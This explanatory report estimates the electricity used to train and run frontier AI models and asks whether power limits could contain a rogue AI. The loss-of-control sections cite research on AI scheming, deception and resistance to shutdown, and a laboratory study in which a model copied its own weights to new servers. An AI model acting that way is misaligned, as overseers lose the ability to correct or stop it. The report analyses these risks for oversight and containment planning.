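# The electricity needs of frontier AI, and whether power limits could contain a rogue AI

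## Why does AI need so much electricity, and what is meant by a rogue AI?

The artificial intelligence (AI) models behind chatbots and coding assistants are enormous calculations. Companies run them on specialised processors in data centres, which are warehouse-sized buildings full of computers. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the worldwide electricity demand of AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand. Because AI depends so heavily on electricity, cutting the power might stop a system that became dangerous and that the people in charge could no longer control.

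Whether power limits could contain a rogue AI depends mostly on how much electricity the system needs and how far that need can fall before the system stops being useful or dangerous. Describing these quantities requires a few units.

### Power, energy and computation

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity at a given moment, measured in watts (W). A thousand watts make a kilowatt (kW), a million make a megawatt (MW), and a billion make a gigawatt (GW). Energy is power multiplied by time. A 1 kW heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A million kilowatt-hours make a gigawatt-hour (GWh), and a billion make a terawatt-hour (TWh). The average American household uses about 10,500 kWh a year, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average power of 1.2 kW, though the actual power rises and falls as the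 oven and air conditioning go on and off. Energy determines the electricity bill, but power matters more to anyone who wants to switch a machine off, because it determines whether a given supply can keep the machine running.

A data centre uses electricity to do arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. An AI chip is a processor built to do huge numbers of these operations at the same time. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics. The usual reference point is the H100, made by the American company NVIDIA. NVIDIA lists its peak speed for 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work, as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. That figure assumes the chip can skip over many zeros, so Epoch AI halves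 it to about 989 trillion for ordinary work. Because newer chips are faster, analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity.

Real workloads run well below a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that utilisation, the share of peak speed a workload achieves, is often 30–50% when companies train models. It is very roughly 10% when they run them, because the chip then spends much of its time idle while data arrive from memory. Epoch AI also estimates that chips delivering 10% of their peak speed still draw about 70% of their peak power. Energy use also depends on how the work is arranged. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on a server with eight H100s. Processing 4,096 images at a time instead of 512 cut the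 total energy by a factor of four.

Training is the computation that produces a model. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts the data well. Ostrovsky puts the training computation for recent frontier models, the most capable of their time, at around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A single H100 chip at 40% utilisation would need about 8,000 years to do that. Companies want the result within months, so they run a great many chips at once, which is the main reason AI needs so much electricity.

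Inference, which means running a finished model to produce output, accounts for the rest. A language model processes text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of a word, and it must do a new round of calculation for every token it writes. One short exchange with a free chatbot uses only about 0.6 watt-hours by Ostrovsky's estimate, but ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion weekly users.

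Training produces a file of numbers, the model's finished parameters, which are usually called weights. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other file. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights take up about 405 gigabytes and fit on a cheap external drive. Llama is called an open-weight model because Meta has published its weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run it. Many other developers keep their weights on their own servers. A power cut halts training and inference, but it does not delete the model, because a file on a disk remains there without electricity.

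### Where the electricity goes

Less than half of the power that enters an AI data centre at peak load reaches the AI chips, according to a December 2025 analysis by Emberson and Cottier of Epoch AI.

A data centre gets its electricity from the grid or from its own on-site power plant, which often burns natural gas. Batteries and generators provide backup if the grid fails. Transformers and converters lose some of the electricity as heat. Cooling uses much more, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which at modern sites must be carried away by liquid coolant through metal plates in the servers. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses together account for about 29% of total electricity use, according to Epoch AI's figures.

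The rest is IT power, the power drawn by the computing equipment. Facility power is the total, including cooling and losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and Epoch AI uses a value of 1.4 at peak load. The network switches between servers and the machines that manage the others use 9% of facility power. Another 22% goes to the parts of each server other than the GPUs. NVIDIA's own eight-H100 server, for example, also contains two ordinary processors, two terabytes of memory, ten storage drives and a set of network cards. The GPUs use about 41%, which Epoch AI rounds to 40%.

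These numbers come largely from the specifications of a later NVIDIA system, the GB200, and none were measured directly. Other sources divide the electricity differently. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, says that GPUs can take 50–60% of the energy in hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of the big cloud companies. Brookings, the American think tank, reports that servers take about 60% of the electricity in data centres generally and around 75% in large ones built for AI, whereas Epoch AI's factors imply 63%. Part of the gap may arise because Epoch AI describes a site at full load and the others describe consumption over time. The overheads may also vary this much between buildings. Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers alone can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

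### A working figure: 1.5 kW per H100

NVIDIA rates the H100 chip at up to 700 W and its eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. The facility power per chip also includes overheads, for which estimates differ.

| Starting point, per H100 | Overheads added | Facility power per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's rating, 0.70 kW | Chips take 50–60% of the total (Ritchie) | 1.17–1.40 kW |
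| Server's rated maximum, 1.275 kW | 10–20% for the rest of the data centre (Epoch AI, on ChatGPT) | 1.40–1.53 kW |
| Chip's rating, 0.70 kW | Chips take 40% of the total (Epoch AI) | 1.75 kW |
| Server's rated maximum, 1.275 kW | Networking × 1.14, cooling and losses × 1.4 (Epoch AI) | 2.03 kW |
| Highest average draw measured in training, 0.97 kW | Networking × 1.14, cooling and losses × 1.4 (Epoch AI) | 1.55 kW |

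Most published estimates are in the upper part of this range. When Epoch AI estimated the power needed for all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold, it multiplied each chip's rating by 2.5, which again gives 1.75 kW for an H100. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) multiplies the chip's rating by 2.03 to account for servers, switches and storage, which gives 1.42 kW before cooling.

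Most of these routes start from a manufacturer's rating, which real servers do not seem to reach. Latif and colleagues recorded a maximum draw of about 8.4 kW on their eight-H100 server, 18% below its rated maximum, even with the chips close to fully busy. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) draws on measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory and a commercial operator, and the highest average for any of its training workloads was 7.79 kW per server. The 0.97 kW in the last row comes from that figure.

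The last row is probably the best guide to an H100's power use under heavy load, because it starts from a measurement. Its overhead factors come from a different NVIDIA system at peak load, however, so the second decimal place isn't meaningful. A reasonable estimate is about 1.5 kW, which could be off by a third for a particular site. An H100 and the equipment that keeps it running therefore draw about a quarter more power than an average American household. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need 150 MW, as much as 125,000 households.

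The 1.5 kW figure applies to actual H100s under heavy load. A chip serving chatbot users draws somewhat less on average. Newer chips generally deliver the same computation for less power, so a data centre full of them needs less than 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent.

### What counts as a rogue AI

"Rogue AI" has no agreed definition. The closest term in the policy literature is "loss of control", which also has several definitions. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, uses it for situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A rogue AI is the system in such a situation. It acts autonomously against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and they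 can no longer adequately constrain it. It need not be malicious or conscious.

Other definitions are stricter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. A system that an engineer could stop by pulling a plug would not count. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which also makes the failure of shutdown part of the definition. RAND's version is more useful for asking what a power cut could do, since it leaves open whether containment would work. Containment means stopping a rogue AI, or at least keeping it from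 spreading and doing further harm. Somani and colleagues warn that it may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

Misuse is a different problem. When someone uses an AI model to write scam emails or break into a company's network, the model does what its user wants, and the police have a person to look for. In an ordinary malfunction, such as a chatbot inventing a court case or a coding assistant deleting the wrong folder, the system does something nobody wanted, but its operator can correct it or switch it off, and its behaviour doesn't interfere with either. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside these everyday reliability failures, but add that the severe cases would involve far more capable systems that use their capabilities to undermine oversight.

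Misuse and rogue AI can overlap. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person might deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be freer. If that system then does things its maker does not want and cannot stop, it has become a rogue AI, and the maker's original intentions are of little help in containing it.

For any of this to happen, on their account, three conditions must be met at once. The system must have the capabilities to undermine control and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, for instance with access to the internet or cloud computing. Of the capabilities they discuss, electricity bears most directly on persistence, the ability to keep operating despite attempts at shutdown. One way to persist is to copy the weights to new hardware, which also needs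 power but may be in a different building, on a different grid, and under a different owner.

Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, calls loss of control "a legitimate near-term concern", citing research in which AI systems showed scheming, deception and resistance to shutdown. The paper also observes that very little work covers what to do once a system is already outside human control. Bengio and colleagues describe at least one laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights to new servers when it had the opportunity. The study's researchers had presented the code and weights to the model as its own.

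Experts disagree widely about how likely a serious loss of control is, and some consider it implausible. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the combination of capabilities needed for it, and that the gap between laboratory demonstrations and robust persistence was still large. That judgement is now eight months old, and by the same report's figures, the length of task that AI agents (systems that use tools and pursue goals with little supervision) can complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months.

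## How much electricity does it take to train a frontier model?

The largest training run with a public estimate probably used between 300 and 500 GWh of electricity. It produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. xAI has never published how much computation the run took, but Epoch AI estimates about 5×10^26 FLOP. The steps from computation to electricity are simple enough to follow by hand.

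### From computation to electricity

The energy a training run needs depends on the amount of computation and on three properties of the chips:

energy = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation) × facility power per chip

The division gives the time a single chip would need to do all the work. Multiplying that time by the facility power per chip gives the energy used.

Suppose Grok 4 was trained on H100s that each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (989 trillion, rounded up), run at 40% utilisation, and need 1.5 kW of facility power. Each chip then does 4×10^14 FLOP per second, so the whole run takes 1.25×10^12 chip-seconds, or about 347 million chip-hours. At 1.5 kW per chip, that is about 520 GWh. If xAI used 100,000 H100s, they would draw 150 MW and finish in about 145 days.

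The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Power | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, 40% utilisation | 150 MW | 145 days | 520 GWh |
| Utilisation of 30% | 150 MW | 193 days | 690 GWh |
| Utilisation of 50% | 150 MW | 116 days | 420 GWh |
| 200,000 chips | 300 MW | 72 days | 520 GWh |
| 10,000 chips | 15 MW | 4 years | 520 GWh |

Utilisation is hard to know from outside the company, and the energy varies by a factor of 1.7 across the usual range of 30–50%. In this simple calculation, the number of chips determines the power but doesn't affect the energy. A developer limited to 15 MW could in principle still do the whole computation, but it would take four years, and the model would be badly out of date by then. A limit on power therefore restricts how quickly someone can train a model of a given size, and only indirectly restricts the size.

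### Checking the result against Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 GWh, about 40% less than the worked example. It starts from 246 million H100-hours, a figure based on what is known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up training for Grok 4. It then multiplies the chip's 700 W rating by 2.03 to include other computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and by 0.75 because average power during training is lower than peak power. The result is 1.28 kW per chip.

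The lower power per chip explains some of the gap, but the difference in chip-hours (246 million against 347 million) explains more. To do 5×10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours, the H100s would have needed a utilisation of about 56%, which is higher than usual. xAI may have done part of the work with 8-bit numbers, which can double a chip's peak speed. Or one of Epoch AI's two estimates may be off. Both rely largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

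A developer that can afford the chips for a training run can usually afford the electricity, which was a small part of the cost of this run. Epoch AI estimates the total cost at $490 million and assumes a price of 8 to 20 cents per kWh, so the 310 GWh would have cost roughly $25 million to $60 million.

Ostrovsky compares the energy used to train Grok 4 with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The town is this small because the comparison counts all energy, including petrol, heating fuel and the fuel burned in power stations. In its Grok 4 estimate, Epoch AI divides total American energy consumption, 94×10^15 British thermal units a year, by 340 million people. The result is about 81,000 kWh per person, so 310 GWh is enough for about 3,800 people.

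The town would be much bigger if we counted only electricity. The United States uses about 4,000 TWh of electricity a year, or nearly 12,000 kWh per person, including offices and factories. At that rate, 310 GWh would supply a town of about 26,000 people for a year, or cover the home electricity use of about 30,000 average households.

### How fast is the power growing?

In August 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit energy research organisation, published *Scaling Intelligence*, a forecast of training power prepared by Epoch AI. The report measures each training run by its peak facility power. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on a cluster drawing 22 MW. Two years later xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on at least 100,000 H100s at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, which had a peak capacity of around 150 MW, or 5% of the local utility's peak demand.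 That works out at 1.5 kW per chip, the same as in the worked example.

The 150 MW figure may be too low for Grok 4. xAI was doubling Colossus to 200,000 chips around that time, and EPRI notes that it isn't clear how many were online for the run. If all 200,000 were in use, the peak would have been closer to 300 MW and the run correspondingly shorter.

Epoch AI estimates that the power demand of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 a year since 2018. Its researchers fitted a trend line through the five models with the most training computation at each date, among those whose power they could estimate, then raised the line to follow the largest runs instead of the average of the five. The line reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025. EPRI describes that year's frontier runs as using roughly 100–150 MW each.

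Training computation has grown much faster than power, by a factor of about four a year. Two things make up the difference. Newer chips do more computation per watt, and developers have let their runs go on for longer, which spreads the same energy over more days. So the growth in power equals the growth in computation divided by the growth in efficiency and by the growth in run length. EPRI's example uses computation growing fourfold, efficiency improving by 40% and runs lengthening by 26%:

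4 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.26 = 2.27

This is close to the trend in the power data. The forecast assumes that computation will keep growing at the same rate, that efficiency will improve slightly faster, and that training runs will lengthen more slowly.

| Growth per year | Historical | Forecast to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | × 4.2 | × 4.2 (range 3.6–4.9) |
| Hardware efficiency | × 1.26–1.40 | × 1.33–1.52 |
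| Length of the run | × 1.26–1.50 | × 1.10–1.20 |
| Peak power | × 2.2 | × 2.6 (range 2.2–2.9) |

The range in the last row comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each of the three growth rates and combined them. Starting from 80 MW in early 2025, five years of growth at 2.2 times a year gives 4.1 GW, and at 2.9 times a year gives 16.4 GW. These figures are the basis for the published forecast of 4–16 GW for the largest training run in 2030. Sixteen gigawatts is more than 1% of US generating capacity.

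The assumption about run length explains most of the acceleration. Many frontier training runs already last about 100 days. If chips and algorithms keep improving, longer runs put a developer at a disadvantage, because a rival can start later with better chips and algorithms and finish at the same time with a better model. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier developers will reach that limit around May 2027, although plausible dates range from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, a developer that wants more computation has to use more chips at once or more efficient ones.

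It could also settle for less computation. EPRI acknowledges that the three growth rates affect one another, and that shorter runs might slow the growth in computation, in which case power would grow more slowly than forecast. The researchers also did not model in detail whether anyone could supply this much electricity.

Some evidence points to a figure at or below the bottom of the range. EPRI also reports that the power capacity of the leading AI supercomputers, measured directly, has grown by a factor of 1.95 a year. At that rate, the same 80 MW would grow to only about 2.3 GW in 2030. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training computation for frontier language models at fivefold a year, faster than the forecast assumes. Several gigawatts by 2030 seems reasonable to expect if investment continues, while 16 GW would require nearly every factor to favor growth.

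### What is known about the models of 2026

Developers do not publish training energy or power figures for the closed models of 2026, whose weights they keep private. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which charts the record for a single run using Epoch AI's database, still listed just "over one hundred megawatts" for August 2026. This probably reflects missing data more than a real halt in growth, since fewer models in the database have power estimates than computation estimates.

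If training computation kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run in mid-2026 needed about 2.5×10^27 FLOP. By the formula, that run would use 2,600 GWh on H100s. On NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, which do about 62% more computation per watt, it would use about 1,600 GWh, or 450 MW for 150 days. EPRI's growth rates imply 260–400 MW for the same date. Both results are rough extrapolations that nobody outside the companies can check.

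OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed the power capacity of all the computing it uses over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The total roughly tripled each year, from about 0.2 GW in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. No single OpenAI training run could have drawn more than 1.9 GW at that date, and any run almost certainly drew far less, because the same chips also served about a billion users and ran the company's experiments.

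### The final run is a small part of development

Estimates like the one for Grok 4 cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data, and trains models it never releases. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a long and expensive run.

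In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much this adds. They used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI and the research spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they went public in Hong Kong. For the Chinese companies, they estimated the cost of the final runs with the formula above, but multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price instead of by power.

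| Company | Research and development spending on computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The percentages are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. If the company's video models are excluded, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

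Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, and the shares of computation may differ. Chips used for experiments spend more time idle or waiting, so a dollar spent on research buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on a final run. This matters less for electricity because a chip working at a small fraction of its peak speed still draws most of its peak power. The spending shares are probably a fair guide to energy use, although chips that sit completely idle would use less.

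If similar shares applied to xAI, the 310 GWh for Grok 4 would correspond to between 1,400 and 3,200 GWh for all research and development. There is no public figure for xAI's share, and some of that research would also benefit later models, so this is only an indication of scale.

Whoever goes first bears most of the cost of exploration. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns from the frontier what works could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training computation, and EPRI estimates that training it took around 3 MW of power. A rogue AI with a working recipe could presumably also skip most of the experiments when training a successor, but to match the largest models it would still need a site, or several sites, drawing at least tens of megawatts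 for months.

### Training across several sites

A power cut at one data centre stops a training run only if the whole run takes place there. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives Grok 3 as an example of a single-site run, whereas OpenAI coordinated the training of GPT-4.5 across many sites. According to EPRI, Google DeepMind has trained its Gemini models in data centres in more than one metropolitan area.

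Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) describes a hypothetical 10 GW training run in the eastern United States. The introduction mentions "a dozen sites", but the detailed design has 23, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each is next to an existing gas power plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could do 5×10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, roughly a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4. Running at full power for that long would use 24 TWh.

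The method is called data parallelism. Every site keeps a copy of the model and processes its own share of a large batch of text. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter to improve the predictions. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients, and each one makes the same update to its copy before starting on the next batch.

The training text can be stored at the sites in advance, so during the run they mainly need to exchange gradients. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, and each gradient contains one number per parameter. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, or roughly one every five seconds. Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch adds little to what the model learns.

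To keep the delay below 5%, each exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second. The main problem is the amount of data rather than the distance, since light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre. Each link between neighbouring sites would have to carry 6 petabits (6×10^15 bits) per second in each direction, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. At that speed an exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

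Such a network would cost little compared with the data centres it connects. Epoch AI estimates $410 million for the fibre and switches, against about $90 billion to build the data centres and about $150 billion more for the server racks. These estimates are theoretical, and nobody has built anything close to this. In the nearest test Epoch AI mentions, NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

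Even so, Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they rely on networks like this. A single site has fewer links that can fail, and it makes scheduling work and saving progress easier. A network across many states needs permits from many authorities, as well as skilled workers and materials in each place. A single large site is also less risky technically, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, while a future method that needs much more communication might work only on one campus. Developers would turn to several sites when they cannot get enough power at one, which Epoch AI thinks likely for runs above 10 GW.

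Some current trends make it easier to spread training across sites. In a growing part of training, the model generates its own data or attempts many practice problems, and separate sites can do this work with much less communication. Epoch AI chose a run without either kind of work as a worst case.

All these examples involve one company with dedicated connections between its sites. Training over the ordinary internet, on computers belonging to many people, is much harder. Epoch AI calculates that a typical business connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the gradients of a model with only about 560 million parameters in one second. Projects such as INTELLECT-1 have trained smaller models with contributors in many places, and the computation used in such projects is growing about 20-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks training a frontier model this way is technically feasible, but that the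 projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, spreading training out makes it harder to detect and to shut down. In Epoch AI's 23-site design, a power cut at one site would interrupt the run, because every update needs a gradient from every site. But the operators could then reorganise the work and continue with the other 22 sites, each of which would still have a full copy of the model.

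## How much electricity does it take to run a model?

A short chatbot answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, enough to keep a 10 W light bulb on for about two minutes. The server that writes the answer may draw 12 kW, but it handles many users' requests at the same time, so each answer accounts for only a small share of the electricity. The server draws most of its power even when few people are using it, so it can't run on one user's share.

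A model's power draw determines whether it can run on a given supply, and the energy it uses per answer or task determines how much work it can do on that supply.

### Why sharing a server saves energy

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which engineers call prefill. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each of these tokens, the AI chips have to read the model's weights from memory, so they spend a lot of time waiting for that data, especially when they serve a single user.

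Batching makes use of this waiting time. If 20 users each need their next token, the chips can fetch the weights once and use them in 20 calculations. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a server with two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 graphics cards. The researchers ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and sent it chatbot prompts at different rates.

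| Requests per second | Server power | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,185 W | 401 | 2.96 J |
| 4 | 1,327 W | 1,158 | 1.15 J |
| 16 | 1,375 W | 1,494 | 0.92 J |

A joule (J) is the energy used by one watt of power in one second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 J. When the server handled 16 times as many requests, its power draw rose by only 16%, and the energy per token fell by more than two-thirds.

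Even at one request per second, the server was often working on several answers at once. When it solved maths problems one at a time, it generated about 48 tokens per second and used 30 J per token, 32 times as much as at the busiest rate.

Operators can't make batches as large as they like. Each conversation takes up chip memory, and long conversations take up more, because the model saves intermediate results to avoid recalculating them. Larger batches can also make each user wait longer.

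### How much energy does one answer take?

Epoch AI estimated in February 2025 that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, used about 0.3 Wh to generate a 500-token answer. Generating a token takes about two FLOP for every parameter the model uses. GPT-4o is probably a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and Epoch AI assumed that it uses 100 billion. A 500-token answer then takes 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 at 10% utilisation can do in about one second. At 70% of a peak facility power of 1,500 W per H100, that second uses 1,050 J, or about 0.3 Wh.

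Researchers at Microsoft started from the number of tokens a busy server can write. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) presented the method in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, which the journal *Joule* published in 2026. In simplified form, their formula is:

energy per query = server power × output tokens ÷ tokens per second × PUE

Oviedo and colleagues took the tokens per second from NVIDIA's benchmarks of fully loaded servers, and assumed that an eight-H100 server typically draws around 70% of its 10.2 kW maximum. They then ran the formula with 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE, for three open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters. The median query used 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. An earlier version of the paper gave a median of 0.34 Wh, so both numbers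 are quoted.

The median answer in this simulation was 300 tokens long. To generate it with 0.31 Wh, a server has to produce roughly 2,300 tokens per second across all its users. If each user receives 40 tokens per second, almost 60 people are sharing the server.

The average is higher than the median because a few long answers use a lot of energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion such queries use 0.73 GWh, or an average of 0.73 Wh each, including an extra 31% for spare servers, networking and quiet periods. Without this overhead, the average is still about 0.56 Wh.

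*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's own measurements of the electricity used by the machines behind its Gemini chatbot. The median text prompt in May 2025 took 0.24 Wh. AI chips accounted for 58% of this, ordinary processors and memory for 25%, idle machines kept ready for busy periods for 10%, and cooling and other overheads for 8%.

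OpenAI has published much less. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he didn't explain what that figure includes. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a short GPT-4o answer uses 0.42 Wh, based on the response times of commercial models and assumptions about the hardware.

| Estimate | Energy | Method | What it counts |
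|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues (Gemini) | 0.24 Wh | Measurement | Median prompt, with servers, idle machines and cooling |
| Epoch AI (GPT-4o) | 0.3 Wh | Calculation from FLOP | 500 output tokens, with servers and cooling |
| Oviedo and colleagues (large open-weight models) | 0.31 Wh | Calculation from server speed | Median query, with servers and cooling |
| Altman (ChatGPT) | 0.34 Wh | Not stated | "Average" query |
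| Jegham and colleagues (GPT-4o) | 0.42 Wh | Calculation from response times | 300 output tokens, with servers and cooling |
| Ostrovsky (free chatbots) | 0.6 Wh | Estimate | 100-word prompt, plus a share of the model's development |

An estimate can depend more on what it includes than on which model it measures. When Google's researchers counted only the active AI chips, they got 0.10 Wh, less than half their full figure. The 0.6 Wh estimate is the highest in the table partly because it is the only one that includes model development.

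*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to count the same equipment. For a short chat answer, they still ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100. The lowest came from a model with only eight billion parameters. The highest goes back to a 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh, often quoted as "ten Google searches". According to Epoch AI, that estimate assumed an outdated chip and 2,000 tokens of output, several times the length of a typical answer. The five estimates for the standard versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, or for comparable large systems, all lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

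Jegham and colleagues' figures for other models are harder to reconcile with the rest. For Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate 2.0 Wh per short answer, whereas Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.39 Wh. Both assume servers with eight H100-class chips, but Jegham and colleagues assume that only eight requests share the server at once. They chose eight because commercial models start answering within about a second, which suggests that few requests are processed together. The ML.ENERGY benchmark, which Oviedo and colleagues cite, supports the lower figure. It recorded 0.21 Wh for the same model, counting only the graphics chips. Bahi multiplies chip-only figures by 1.72 to include other energy use, and applying that factor here gives 0.36 Wh.

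For ordinary chat in 2025, about 0.3 Wh per answer is a solid figure. A billion such answers a day would draw about 14 MW on average, by Bahi's calculation, less than a tenth of the power of the cluster that trained Grok 4.

### Reasoning models

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Users often don't see this text, but the model still has to generate it. Oviedo and colleagues also simulated queries with a median of 5,000 output tokens, which they describe as 15 times longer than usual. The median energy per query rose to 3.91 Wh, with an interquartile range of 2.15–7.05 Wh. They attribute the increase to the extra tokens and to the fact that a server can handle fewer long requests at once. The true figure may be higher, because the simulation assumes that a server doesn't slow down as an answer grows beyond 4,000 tokens.

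In direct measurements for the ML.ENERGY benchmark, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a median of 7.45 Wh per answer on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, with answers averaging about 11,300 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues convert this to 20.9 Wh on H100s. For prompts of 10,000 tokens, Jegham and colleagues estimate 34 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 and 39 Wh for OpenAI's o3, but they assume small batches, which probably inflates these numbers too.

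Luo and colleagues tested whether reasoning tokens use more energy than ordinary ones. They gave Qwen3.8-27B problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with its reasoning mode on and off. The energy per token differed by less than 1% between the two modes. With reasoning on, the model wrote 10,506 tokens per problem instead of 5,991, and the energy per problem rose proportionally, from 50 to 87 Wh. These totals are far above the 3.91 Wh of the Microsoft simulation, even though the model is much smaller, because the server was working on one problem at a time. Generating 10,506 tokens would have taken less than 3 Wh at the energy per token measured when the server was handling many requests at once.

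### Agents that work for hours

An agent may work for hours after a single instruction. It reads files, runs a command, looks at the result and decides what to do next, and each step is a new request to the model. Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that energy per query is a poor measure for such systems and that energy per completed task is more useful.

Most of the tokens an agent processes are ones it reads rather than writes. At every step, the model has to consider everything the agent has read and written so far, which can be hundreds of pages. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o would need about 2.5 Wh to process a prompt of 10,000 tokens and almost 40 Wh for 100,000 tokens. Repeating this work at every step would be extremely wasteful, so servers cache the intermediate results for text they have already processed. Reading those results back takes much less energy than recomputing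 them.

Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, counted the tokens he used in eight weeks of work with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), he reports that his 1,138 typed instructions led to more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were cached text that the model read again, and 0.4% were output.

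The token counts are exact, but Anthropic doesn't publish the energy per token. Hausfather estimates 150 Wh per instruction, with a range of 60–290 Wh. His central estimates are 0.6 kWh for a typical session and 3 kWh for an average day. On his busiest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large geographical dataset, the total reached 11 kWh.

Hausfather's average instruction used 2.9 million tokens. His estimate can be checked with the factors that *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) derived from Epoch AI's work.

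| Type of token | Number per instruction | Energy per million tokens | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached text, read again | 2,780,000 | 39 Wh | 109 Wh |
| New input | 104,000 | 390 Wh | 41 Wh |
| Output | 12,000 | 1,950 Wh | 23 Wh |
| Total | 2,900,000 | | 172 Wh |

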